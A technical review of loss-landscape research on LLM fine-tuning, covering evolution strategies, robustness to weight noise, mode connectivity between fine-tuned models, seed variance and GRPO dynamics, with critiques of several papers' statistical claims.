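Evolution strategies (ES), which search by trying random changes to the weights, can fine-tune models with billions of weights using only about 30 changes per step. Classical theory suggests that the number of changes needed should grow with the number of weights. *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a small number of strongly curved directions determine most of the improvement, and that the number of these directions does not grow in proportion to model size. If so, whether a random change helps depends only on its components along those directions, and adding billions of flat directions would not make helpful changes rarer.

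They tested this on Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, using maths word problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice science questions (ARC-C) and sentence completion (WinoGrande). For each model, task and noise level, they made 240 randomly perturbed copies of the model and scored them on 320 prompts. They estimated the expected gain of the best copy out of N, as a fraction of the gap between the original score and a perfect one. With noise of 0.0003 per weight, the gain levelled off at around 30 to 40 copies, and larger models did not need systematically more copies.

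More noise soon became harmful. On GSM8K, 43.3% of the perturbed 7B models beat the original at a noise level of 0.0003, 10.8% at 0.001, and none at 0.003. The 0.5B model was more fragile, and only 3.3% of its perturbed copies beat the original at 0.0003.

These results fit the proposal but are weak evidence for it. On any smooth function with a non-zero slope, about half of all sufficiently small random changes are improvements, in any number of dimensions, because the opposite of a helpful change is harmful. The levelling off is not distinctive either, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge. The expected best of 10, 30 and 50 draws from a normal distribution is 1.54, 2.04 and 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so it levels off too. The experiment does suggest that the average damage from curvature did not grow uncontrollably with model size. That average depends on the sum of the eigenvalues,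 which can be the same for a few steep directions as for many shallow ones.

Choosing and scoring the winner on the same 320 prompts also inflates the gains. Suppose a perturbation leaves the model's real ability unchanged but flips ten of its answers, each as likely to become right as wrong. The best of 30 such copies would still gain about 6.5 correct answers, or 2 percentage points. The 3B model solved 90% of the GSM8K prompts, so this would be a fifth of its remaining gap, the same order of magnitude as the gains in the experiment.

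Chance may have affected the unperturbed models' scores too. At noise 0.0001, 86.7% of the perturbed 1.5B models beat the original on GSM8K. Near the top of a smooth hill, no more than about half should score higher, so the original probably scored low by chance on those prompts.

Liang and colleagues estimate the Hessian only in an appendix, for the GSM8K reward averaged over random noise. They report that the curvature concentrates in fewer directions as the models grow. But their most negative eigenvalues are around −10¹². When a score between 0 and 1 is averaged over noise of size σ, its curvature cannot exceed about 0.48/σ² in magnitude. Even at σ = 0.0001, the smallest noise in their other experiments, the limit is about 5 × 10⁷. Sampling error therefore probably dominates these estimates, and it remains unclear whether most of the curvature in fine-tuning lies in a few directions.

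### Why reward can rise and then fall

Liang and colleagues also wanted to explain why the training reward in their runs often rose and then fell, even though the settings stayed fixed. They saw this with both ES and GRPO when training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 100 GSM8K problems. Overfitting can't explain the fall, because it was in the training reward.

Their explanation needs only one hill. Near the top, they approximate the reward as

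J(x) = 1 − ½ Σ λᵢxᵢ²

where xᵢ is the distance from the best point along direction i and λᵢ is the curvature there. Each update moves the weights part of the way back to the best point and adds a random error:

xᵢ(new) = (1 − αλᵢ)xᵢ + sz

Here α is the learning rate, z is a standard normal number drawn anew at each step, and s is the size of the error. For ES, s = ασ/√P, where σ is the size of the random changes and P is the number tried per step. The starting distance is multiplied by 1 − αλᵢ at each step, while the variance from the errors grows towards s²/[1 − (1 − αλᵢ)²].

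In this example, a steep direction has λ = 1, a shallow direction has λ = 0.01, and α and s are both 0.1. Training starts at distance 1 from the best point along the steep direction and at the best point along the shallow one.

| Step | Expected loss of reward, steep direction | Expected loss of reward, shallow direction | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5000 | 0.0000 | 0.5000 |
| 10 | 0.0839 | 0.0005 | 0.9156 |
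| 36 | 0.0266 | 0.0017 | 0.9717 |
| 500 | 0.0263 | 0.0158 | 0.9579 |
| Long run | 0.0263 | 0.0250 | 0.9487 |

Nearly all the improvement along the steep direction comes within the first 30 steps. Errors along the shallow direction build up over hundreds of steps, because the gradient there pulls the weights back only weakly. The reward therefore peaks at step 36 and then slowly declines. In the long run, both directions add almost the same amount to the loss, because the curvature λ nearly cancels out of the final loss, s²/[2α(2 − αλ)].

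With ten shallow directions instead of one, the reward peaks at 0.959 at step 25 and eventually falls to 0.724. With the original two directions and four times as many random changes per step, the reward peaks later, at step 43, and its long-run value is higher, at 0.987. This agrees with the real ES runs, where larger populations delayed and reduced the fall.

This landscape has only one maximum, and the weights never leave the hill. Someone watching the reward curve might still conclude that the run had left a good solution for a worse one, or had missed the best solution altogether. Lowering the noise would show whether the run was still on the same hill or had moved to a worse basin. If the errors stopped completely in the example, the remaining loss along the shallow direction would shrink tenfold in about 1,150 steps. A run that had crossed into a worse basin would not recover this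 way.

Liang and colleagues do not rule out such crossings. In a landscape with two wells, the expected time to cross grows exponentially with the ratio of barrier height to noise strength. In their 5,000-step simulations, no run crossed when this ratio was 1,778, 15% crossed at 5.9, and all crossed at 0.6. Both mechanisms can make the reward fall, so the shape of the reward curve alone is not enough to identify the cause.

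The quadratic model also fits poorly with the idea that only a few directions are curved. Drift along a perfectly flat direction doesn't reduce reward, and drift along each curved direction eventually reduces it by about the same amount. A large fall in reward therefore requires many curved directions in this model, even if most of them are only slightly curved.

### A flat floor in right-or-wrong scores

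Chen and colleagues plotted benchmark scores instead of training loss. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and a Mistral 8B model, all already fine-tuned for chat, on general knowledge (MMLU), maths (GSM8K), coding (HumanEval) and refusing harmful requests (AdvBench). Each answer counts as right or wrong, or as safe or unsafe.

A plot along a random direction is called the "most-case" landscape because different random directions gave nearly identical results. Scores stayed almost constant up to a certain amount of noise and then collapsed. Qwen2.5-7B's coding score was 0.88 without noise, 0.89 at a noise level of 0.001, 0.80 at 0.003, 0.45 at 0.005 and zero at 0.006. In Llama and Qwen, the flat region for safety was about as wide as the one for general knowledge, but in Mistral it was much narrower.

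The flat regions grew with model size. Qwen2.5-0.5B had no clear basin, and the 32B model's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7B model's. This roughly matches the fragility of the 0.5B model in Liang and colleagues' tests.

The flat floor comes largely from the scoring. Suppose a model chooses between a right and a wrong answer, and the right one leads by a margin m in log-probability, so the loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ). If noise shrinks the margin from 2 to 1 to 0.1, the loss rises from 0.13 to 0.31 to 0.64, but the model still picks the right answer. When the margin turns negative, the score drops from 1 to 0 at once. Chen and colleagues found that the surface is smooth and has no flat floor when they use likelihood, which supervised fine-tuning optimises. A flat score is therefore not a minimum of the training loss or evidence of a plateau in training.

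Chen and colleagues argue that the floor reflects more than a threshold on single tokens. When they added noise to the model and always chose the most probable token, the wording of a refusal changed but the model still refused. This example, which covers one harmful request and a handful of noisy models, supports their point that the wording can change without affecting whether the model refuses. However, classifying each reply as safe or unsafe also imposes a threshold.

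They also estimated how common such directions are by drawing random directions, counting how many preserve the score, and calculating an exact lower limit on the true share. For Qwen2.5-7B's safety score, they report with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions preserve the score at noise 0.01. At 0.02, the figure is 65%. The confidence applies to the share of random directions, not to any particular direction that training takes.

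The noise scales in the paper are also hard to reconcile. The stated settings for this test go up to 0.003, and the coding score had reached zero at 0.006. Liang and colleagues' results imply that the same model solves almost no GSM8K problems at 0.01. The model may still refuse requests at noise levels where it can no longer code or do maths, or the paper may use more than one scale. Either way, 0.01 is not a safe amount of noise for the model as a whole.

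### Worst-case and fine-tuning directions

Chen and colleagues used gradients to search for the change of fixed length that increased the loss most. Every ability they tested collapsed at the smallest step they plotted along this "worst-case" direction. A model can therefore tolerate almost all random changes of a given size and still fail under a much smaller change in the worst-case direction.

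Fine-tuning directions fell between these extremes. Chen and colleagues drew a line from Qwen2.5-7B to each of several fine-tuned versions and extended it. The scores behaved much as they did under random noise in the direction of the developers' long-context version. The flat region was narrower towards a version trained on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. Safety collapsed quickly towards a version trained for ten steps on harmful examples, while the other abilities survived. They also followed gradients computed on code with hidden security flaws and on secure code. The basin for general knowledge was similarly wide in both directions, but the safety basin was much narrower in the insecure-code direction.

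### What the size of a basin guarantees

Chen and colleagues turn basin size into a limit on how much any fine-tuning can damage a score. Let p be the model's average score when its weights carry random noise of size σ. If fine-tuning moves the weights a distance D, the average score under the same noise is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The argument doesn't depend on the network. If D is small compared with σ, the noisy copies of the original model and those of the fine-tuned model are spread over nearly the same weights, so their average scores must be close. The limit applies to a model with noise in its weights, and not directly to the model that developers would deploy.

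With σ = 0.003 and p = 0.9, the guaranteed score is 0.83 after moving the weights by 0.001, 0.61 after moving them by 0.003, and only 0.02 after moving them by 0.01. Fine-tuning moves them much further. Alpaca training moved Qwen2.5-7B by 0.25 or 3.14, depending on the learning rate, and a run on AdvBench's harmful examples moved it by 0.071. Even at 0.071, the guaranteed score is practically zero, and none of the fine-tuned models in the paper is close enough to its starting point for the guarantee to be useful.

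The guarantee covers only a tiny distance because it has to hold in the worst direction. Noise of 0.003 on each of 7 billion weights has a total length of about 251, roughly 25,000 times the distance of 0.01 at which the guarantee has almost vanished. The paper treats 251 as the radius of the basin and states that all common fine-tuning stays inside it, but its list includes a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B whose weights moved 359. Distance also predicts harm poorly, since the run on harmful examples moved the weights less than either Alpaca run.

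### Training for a wider basin

A developer can enlarge a basin by training a model to withstand noise. Chen and colleagues' Gaussian-augmented optimiser (GO) adds random noise to the weights, computes the gradient at the noisy weights, and applies the update to the original weights. This minimises the average loss over a neighbourhood of the weights.

They pretrained a 127-million-parameter model on web text with GO and another with AdamW. After 300,000 steps, GO's loss was slightly higher, at 2.97 compared with 2.94. Fine-tuning both models on Alpaca then raised the loss on the original web text to 3.37 for GO and 3.49 for AdamW. The GO model therefore forgot about a quarter less, and it learned the new task almost as quickly. In shorter runs, the difference under noise was larger. Noise of 0.035 raised the AdamW model's loss from 3.05 to 7.41 and the GO model's from 3.11 to 3.52.

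Chen and colleagues also tried sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which trains against an approximation of the most damaging small change to the weights and takes twice as much computation per step. When they fine-tuned the models on C4, another collection of web text, a SAM-trained model had a lower loss on the original data than a GO-trained one after the weights had moved a short distance. GO was better only after they had moved further.

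The paper justifies GO theoretically by arguing that useful fine-tuning should do no more damage than random noise. Its measurements contradict this for weight changes of equal length. Noise of 0.005 per weight raised the AdamW model's loss only from 3.05 to 3.07, while fine-tuning on C4 raised it to 3.51 after moving the weights a hundredth as far. Resistance to noise may still help predict which model will forget less, but it does not limit how much damage fine-tuning can do.

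### What lies outside the neighbourhood

Lanczos can find descent directions that random slices miss if it runs for enough steps on the right loss. But even a full, exact Hessian at the final weights would not show whether a better minimum exists elsewhere. In the earlier one-variable example, replacing the lower minimum with a hill would not change the slope or curvature at the higher minimum.

Noise has the same limitation unless it is large enough to reach the other basin, and in the models above, large random noise destroyed the model's abilities long before it produced better weights. Showing that a run ended in a spurious minimum requires finding better weights, either by training again or by searching further away.

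## Comparing separately trained models

Training again with a different random seed is the most direct way to find out whether a run missed better weights. The seed changes the order of the examples and the starting values of any new weights. If the second run reaches a clearly lower training loss on the same data, the first run missed better weights. If the losses are about equal, researchers can still measure the loss at points between the two models' weights and test whether the models behave alike on unfamiliar inputs.

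### The loss barrier

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the weights of two trained models. A fraction t of the way along the straight line from the first to the second, the weights are (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂. The loss barrier is the largest rise in loss along this line, measured from the line joining the models' own losses:

barrier = max over 0 ≤ t ≤ 1 of { L((1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂) − [(1 − t)L(θ₁) + tL(θ₂)] }

*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) defines the barrier between two models as the most that the loss rises above the line joining their losses, along the straight path between their weights. Suppose the two models have losses of 0.40 and 0.44, and the model halfway between them has a loss of 0.45. The line is at 0.42 there, so the barrier is 0.03 unless the loss rises further above the line elsewhere on the path. If the barrier is close to zero, the models have linear mode connectivity.

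Other papers, including *BUMP* (2026), follow a 2020 paper by Frankle and colleagues and subtract the average of the two models' losses from the highest loss on the path between them. If the models have losses of 0.40 and 0.44, this formula gives a barrier of 0.02 even when the loss rises evenly from one to the other, because the highest loss, 0.44, is 0.02 above the average. The formula therefore suits only models with nearly equal losses.

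### What a barrier means

Two models with no barrier between them are in the same basin, but another basin may have lower loss. In the earlier one-variable example, runs starting at x = 2 and x = 1.5 both settle near x = 0.95, with no barrier between them, and neither reaches the lower minimum near x = −1.05. Fine-tuning runs also start close together, so reaching the same basin is weak evidence that no better one exists.

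A barrier doesn't make either model worse. Take a network with two hidden units that computes

f(x) = v₁ max(0, w₁x) + v₂ max(0, w₂x)

If w₁ = v₁ = 1 and w₂ = v₂ = −1, the output equals x for every input. Swapping the two units changes all four weights but leaves the output the same. Halfway between the original and the swapped version, all four weights are zero, so the output is zero too. If the task is to reproduce x, both versions fit perfectly, but there is a large loss barrier between them.

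*BUMP* describes how Ainsworth and colleagues removed barriers between independently trained networks by reordering the units of one to match the other. Transformers have other symmetries, and LoRA adds another, because changing the sign of both B and A leaves the update BA the same. Averaging the factors of these two equivalent versions gives zero, so a fair comparison of LoRA runs should interpolate the full weights, W + γBA, instead of the factors. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) searches for transformations that align two independently pretrained models before measuring the barrier.

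The loss can also rise along the straight line between two models but stay low along a curved path. With a single weight there is no other path, but a model with billions of weights has many possible paths around a region of high loss. If the loss stays low along some curve between two models, neither is at the bottom of an enclosed pit.

### Models fine-tuned from the same weights

Frankle and colleagues trained two copies of a network from the same starting weights but with different data orders, a design that *Model Merging* (2026) describes in detail. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), models usually have linear mode connectivity if they share early training or if their symmetries have been aligned. Fine-tuning runs share all of their pretraining, so we might expect them to end in the same basin.

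Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, compared image classifiers fine-tuned from pretrained weights with classifiers trained from random weights. They pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and fine-tuned on chest X-rays and on photographs, clip art and quick sketches. Test performance did not drop along the straight line between the weights of two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, and some models on that line did slightly better than both ends. Models trained from random weights had clear barriers between them, even when both started from the same random weights.

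The fine-tuned models were also closer together. On clip art, the distance between two of them was 178, compared with 822 for two models trained from random weights. On chest X-rays, the distances were much more similar, at 200 and 255, but the barrier still appeared only between the models trained from random weights, so distance alone doesn't explain the barriers.

The finding that fine-tuned models share a basin is empirical and comes from image models. Neyshabur and colleagues themselves note that transfer learning works differently for text.

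In *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models*, Qin, Qian and colleagues (2022) ran similar tests on T5-base, an early text-to-text model. They used MNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and a reading-comprehension task. For each pair of models, they scored 24 evenly spaced points on the line between them and averaged the results over three repetitions.

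With full fine-tuning, changing the data order caused no drop in performance along the path between the models. Adding different random noise to the pretrained weights before training made little difference either. Two models trained on separate halves of MNLI also had no barrier between them, so the connection does not depend on having memorised the same examples.

The results were different for adapters, which are small trainable modules inserted into a frozen model. They had about 2% as many trainable weights as full fine-tuning. Changing the data order caused only a slight drop, but changing the random starting values caused a large one. Some of the larger drop may come from symmetries, because two adapters that start differently can learn the same function with their hidden units in a different order.

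The adapters also turned out not to be in isolated pits. Qin and colleagues joined them with the curve

φ(t) = (1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²θ₂

The ends of the curve were fixed at the two trained models, and its parameters, θ, were trained to minimise the average loss along it. Performance then no longer dropped significantly between the two models.

Pretraining seems to create this connectivity early. When Qin and colleagues retrained RoBERTa-base from scratch and fine-tuned copies from successive checkpoints, the performance drop between copies under full fine-tuning disappeared for checkpoints with more than 6,250 pretraining steps. Those steps took about 5% of the computation used to pretrain BERT, a similar older model. *Recyclable Tuning for Continual Pre-training* (Qin, Qian and colleagues, 2023) showed that shared history matters. Performance fell sharply between fine-tuned versions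 of two independently pretrained RoBERTa models, but only slightly when one pretrained model was a further-trained version of the other.

Fine-tuning two models toward opposite goals does not necessarily create a barrier between them. Rofin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2022), in *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models*, trained one copy of GPT-2 Large on positive film reviews and another on negative ones. As they moved the weights from the negative model to the positive one, the generated text grew steadily more positive and stayed about equally fluent. They measured fluency by how well a larger GPT-2 model predicted the text, not by the loss that either copy was trained to minimise.

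### Similar scores, different behaviour

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top. Accuracy on new MNLI examples was between 83.6% and 84.8% in every run, and pairs of models agreed on 93.1% of the labels on average.

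They then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which common shortcuts give the wrong answer. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor, but a model that only checks for shared words will predict that it does. On pairs like this, where the subject and object are swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

McCoy and colleagues suggested that the loss surface has many equally attractive local minima. Their experiment did not test this, because they compared the models' behaviour and never measured the loss at points between the models. The same results could come from a single broad basin whose models all fit MNLI but behave differently on other data.

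Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) looked for the basins in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*. They interpolated between every pair of McCoy and colleagues' 100 models, measuring the loss on 512 examples at steps of one tenth. They also replaced the barrier with the "convexity gap", the largest barrier on any part of the line. Suppose two models each have a loss of 0.40, and between them the loss dips to 0.30, rises to 0.38 and dips to 0.30 again. The ordinary barrier is zero because the loss never exceeds 0.40, but the convexity gap is 0.08, the rise between the two dips.

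The models fell into a cluster of 88 and a cluster of 12, with larger gaps between clusters than within them:

| | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on MNLI | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| Accuracy on HANS word-overlap pairs | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| Standard deviation on those pairs, in points | 11.0 | 3.3 |

The two clusters clearly differ in accuracy on HANS, but most of the variation is within the larger cluster. Based on the figures in the table, the split between clusters explains only about 29% of the variance in accuracy on these pairs. A continuous measure of each model's position relative to the two clusters predicts accuracy better, which suggests that behaviour changes gradually across the landscape as well as differing between basins.

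Which basin looks better also depends on the test. The smaller cluster tends to do better on HANS pairs that penalise a different shortcut, the assumption that a sentence implies every clause inside it. Juneja and colleagues think these models avoid that shortcut because they use too little syntactic information to learn it.

The clusters were less striking on other tasks. For duplicate questions, their average scores on a test with altered word order differed only slightly, at 43.6 and 42.4. On a grammar task, one of the 48 models accounted for all the large gaps. That model did best on sentences from new sources, but one model isn't enough to establish a pattern.

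These results could be consistent with those of Qin and colleagues, who found no barrier on MNLI. If 12 of 100 runs are in a separate basin, only 21% of random pairs have one model in each basin, so there is about a 50% chance that none of three random pairs would reveal the division. The models and training setups also differed, so a second basin may not exist for T5-base.

### Whether the basins trap training

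Juneja and colleagues followed the duplicate-question models through training. Models near the boundary sometimes drifted into the larger cluster, while those near the centre of either cluster moved further in. They concluded that the basins are distinct local minima that can trap a training run.

The paper's appendix weakens this conclusion. It reports that curved paths of almost constant loss were easy to find between a shortcut-reliant MNLI model and one that generalised better, so a run could move from one to the other with little increase in loss. Gradient descent may still never take such a path, because a flat path has no slope for it to follow. BERT's default schedule also lowers the learning rate to zero, which would keep models in place late in training even without a barrier.

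Along the curves, loss on HANS rose to a peak while the training-task loss stayed nearly constant. Many of the weights that fit the task equally well therefore relied more on shortcuts than the better-generalising model that gradient descent had found, so a wider search that spread out evenly over such weights could do worse. On the straight line between two shortcut-reliant models, however, some models had lower HANS loss than either end, though their accuracy was not consistently higher.

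Some of the clustering probably comes from the new classifier, whose random starting weights cause large gradients in the pretrained model. When Juneja and colleagues trained the classifier alone before training everything together, the clusters mostly disappeared. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but more pretraining, did better on HANS and showed no clear clusters, although its barriers were about as large. Generative language models usually need no new classifier, so full fine-tuning doesn't introduce this source of clustering.

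### Failed runs

Some BERT runs do end with a much higher training loss than others. *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow, 2020) studied BERT-large on small datasets, where some seeds produced models no better than always guessing the most common answer. On RTE, which also tests whether one sentence follows from another, the training loss of failed runs stayed near ln 2 ≈ 0.69, the loss of a model that gives both answers a probability of one half.

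The gradients in the lower layers of these models had almost vanished, so most of the network barely changed. Mosbach and colleagues traced the problem largely to steps that were too large early in training. The Adam optimiser divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. Both averages start at zero, and the second stays too low for much longer. This makes early steps too large unless a correction factor shrinks them, and the original BERT recipe left this factor out. With the usual settings, the omission makes the tenth step about 6.5 times as large and the hundredth about 3.2 times as large, and a run on RTE lasts fewer than 500 steps.

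Restoring the correction and training for 20 passes over the data instead of 3 fixed most of the problem. Over 25 seeds, average accuracy on RTE rose from 50.9% to 67.3%. On the grammar task CoLA, the average score rose from 45.6 to 62.1 and its standard deviation fell from 25.6 to 1.8. Ordinary gradient descent could therefore find better weights without a wider search.

Vanishing gradients explain how the runs failed, but they do not rule out a spurious minimum. Mosbach and colleagues also plotted the training loss on the plane through the pretrained, failed and successful weights. The failed model was in a "bad" valley, with a barrier between it and the successful one. But the loss may still fall in a direction outside that plane, and the top layers of failed models still had large gradients. One would have to measure curvature at the failed weights, or continue training from them with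 a better schedule, to tell whether they are on a plateau or at a minimum.

The supervised loss can't be negative, so a run with a training loss of 10⁻⁵ is at most 10⁻⁵ above the global minimum. Some of Mosbach and colleagues' successful runs reached this level, but models with equally low training loss still differed in accuracy on new examples. This bound is useful only when training can bring the loss almost to zero, as it can on a few thousand labelled examples. It can't show whether a short run on long answers is near the global minimum if the run ends with a loss well above zero.

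Even differences in test accuracy can exaggerate how much the seed matters. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned BERT-base and BERT-large 1,000 times each on a paraphrase task. For BERT-base, the standard deviation of the test error was 0.80 percentage points, but it would be only an estimated 0.21 points with an unlimited test set. Most of the apparent variation came from which test examples each model happened to get right. The 15% of BERT-base runs that did best on validation data beat the average test score by only 0.09 points.

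For BERT-large, the two standard deviations were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so its runs really differed in quality. Restarting with new seeds is useful when some runs fail outright, but much less useful when all of them train normally.

### Larger and newer models

In recent experiments on larger models, scores on standard tests differed little between seeds. *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?* (2026) repeated LoRA training three times on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. With random training inputs, the standard deviations of the scores on general knowledge, maths and coding were between 0.3 and 0.8 points. The inputs were unusual, and three runs can easily miss a rare outcome. If 12% of runs ended in a different basin, all three runs would miss it 68% of the time.

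Models with similar scores can also differ in their individual answers. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) found significant variation in both scores and individual answers on the language-understanding benchmarks GLUE and SuperGLUE.

Several newer pretrained models also have linear mode connectivity with their chat versions. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) interpolated between the two. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the loss on ordinary text fell steadily from the chat version to the pretrained one. In Llama-3.2-1B, interpolating only the last block of layers produced a barrier of about 2.76. There were also large barriers between Qwen2.5-1.5B and two versions of it with extensive further training on code and maths. A shared starting point therefore does not guarantee connectivity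 if training moves the weights far.

These comparisons measure a model against its own starting point, on a loss that the later training did not optimise, so they don't show whether two fine-tuning runs end in the same basin. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) comes closer by comparing two reinforcement learning runs that started from the same fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B model and optimised different sampling behaviour. Coding performance changed smoothly along the line between the two trained models' weights, and some interpolated models solved problems that neither the trained models nor models extrapolated beyond them solved.

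Yang, Si and colleagues (2026), in *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation*, interpolated between the Instruct version of Qwen3-4B, which gives short answers, and the Thinking version, which gives long ones. Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks was 78.4% for Instruct, 85.3% halfway to Thinking, 89.9% at 70% of the way, and 88.2% for Thinking, so there was no drop at the points tested. They also argue that the models share a basin because the cosine similarity of their weights is above 0.99 in every layer. This is much weaker evidence, because two weight vectors with a similarity of 0.99 can still differ by 14% of their length, and a much smaller change in the wrong direction can ruin a model.

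*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) reports barriers between runs of a newer model, OLMo-1B, fine-tuned on GSM8K maths problems. The study compared each run with a copy whose training was slightly altered at one step. Earlier alterations produced higher barriers, which fits the idea that runs sharing more of their training stay closer together. But barriers were also higher when fine-tuning started from later pretraining checkpoints. Qin and colleagues found the opposite with RoBERTa, so more pretraining does not always bring runs into the same basin.

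As in the BERT era, nearly identical training can also produce models that behave differently. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained five copies of each model with different seeds. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters had a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, though random sampling of the answers may have added to the difference. All the copies became more harmful than the original model.

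No study has tested whether separate basins cause such differences in current models. The interpolation studies above compare too few runs to find a minority basin like the one in BERT, and none links barriers to behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. Repeating the BERT experiment on current models would also require several kinds of test, because results on one unfamiliar dataset may not carry over to another. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2025) compared checkpoints of OLMo2 and OPT models during fine-tuning. After accounting for performance on the training task, it found that doing well on one unfamiliar dataset could go with doing better or worse on another, depending on the model.

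Repeating only the fine-tuning may also miss the largest source of variation. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) repeated pretraining with different seeds and then fine-tuned each model on the same task. Among models whose final pretraining losses were within 5% of one another, performance on unfamiliar inputs after fine-tuning varied 7.2-fold. The paper also fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models with 14 data orders each. Whether a model performed well or poorly depended much on the fine-tuning seed only for models near the boundary between the two.

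## Reinforcement learning and answers that are never sampled

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on supplied answers, however improbable they are under the current model, whereas reinforcement learning uses only answers that the model itself produces. If the model never samples a correct answer to a problem, there is none to reinforce, even if a small change in the weights would make correct answers common. Most of the studies below use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer, usually to a maths or coding problem.

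### The GRPO update

For each prompt, GRPO samples K answers and gives each one a reward rᵢ. Every token in answer i then gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the K rewards) / (standard deviation of the K rewards)

Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable. The objective, as Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, set it out, is the average over tokens of

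min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

Here ρ is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability when the model sampled it, and the clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With the usual ε of 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by 20%, which means at 0.6 for a token sampled at 0.5 and at 0.0012 for a token sampled at 0.001.

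If all K answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, so Cui and colleagues discard groups whose answers are all right or all wrong.

In the earlier example, where a right answer has a probability of 1 in 1,000, only about 0.8% of groups of 8 contain one, so the first success takes about 125 groups on average. In that group, the right answer gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each of the seven wrong ones gets about −0.38, so a single success has a large effect. But a run that makes 20 passes over its data, with one group per problem each time, has only a 15% chance of sampling a right answer to this problem. This may be why some small models fail to learn the number puzzle Countdown with GRPO.

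Learning to solve easier problems can raise the probability of solving the hard one above 1 in 1,000, because all prompts share the same weights. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes a curriculum for this reason.

### A rare answer that is better

A softmax policy gives each answer a score, called a logit, and makes the answer's probability proportional to e raised to that score. Suppose a prompt has a common answer with probability 0.999 and reward 0.5, and a rare answer with probability 0.001 and reward 1. The expected reward J is 0.5005. The slope of J with respect to an answer's logit is the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and J. For the rare answer this is

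0.001 × (1 − 0.5005) ≈ 0.0005

The slope is positive, and J keeps rising as the rare answer becomes more probable, so the model is on a plateau and not at a local optimum. Exact gradient ascent with a learning rate of 1 would need about 1,000 steps to raise the rare answer's probability to 50%. Starting from a probability of one in a million, gradient ascent would need about a million steps.

Real training has to estimate the slope from samples, and this can push the rare answer's probability toward zero. The simplest method multiplies the gradient for each sampled answer by its raw reward. Every sample of the common answer then makes that answer more probable, because its reward of 0.5 is positive. On average, samples of the rare answer more than offset this, but the rare answer's probability keeps falling until one appears. With one sample per step and a learning rate of 1, its probability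 halves after 1,000 steps if it is never sampled.

GRPO avoids this problem because eight copies of the common answer receive equal rewards and so change nothing. This protection fails if there is also a worse answer. Suppose a bad answer has probability 0.1 and reward 0, leaving 0.899 for the common answer and 0.001 for the rare one. A group with seven common answers and one bad answer raises the common answer's logit, lowers the bad answer's by the same amount and leaves the rare answer's unchanged. Because the probabilities must sum to 1, the rare answer's probability falls to about 0.00076 with a learning rate of 1 and no clipping. If the rare answer has still not been sampled when the bad answer's probability reaches 0.001, the rare answer's probability is about 0.0001. In this example, even the exact gradient initially lowers the rare answer's probability.

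Sampling noise can also reduce variety among equally good answers. If a model is equally likely to give either of two right answers, reinforcing whichever one it samples makes that answer more probable and the policy less varied. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*. If every sampled answer receives a reward of 1, the expected change in the weights is zero, yet the expected entropy (the randomness of the model's output) falls, provided that entropy is a concave function of the weights along the possible updates. The theorem also holds if every answer receives −1, even though that might seem to spread the probabilities out. GRPO makes no update when all rewards in a group are equal, so this noise affects it only through groups with mixed rewards.

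### What the convergence theorems cover

Agarwal and colleagues (2019; journal version 2021) proved that gradient ascent on a softmax policy converges to the best policy if the gradients are exact and every situation has its own separate logits, so no spurious optimum can trap training under these conditions. Mei and colleagues built on this result in 2020, proving that the gap to the best policy shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by the number of steps. But the constant is larger the lower the best answer's probability falls during training, so the guarantee is weakest when the best answer is rare.

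Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, derived a related bound for language models:

gap to the best reward ≤ (size of the gradient) × √H × |D| / (probability of the most likely best answer)

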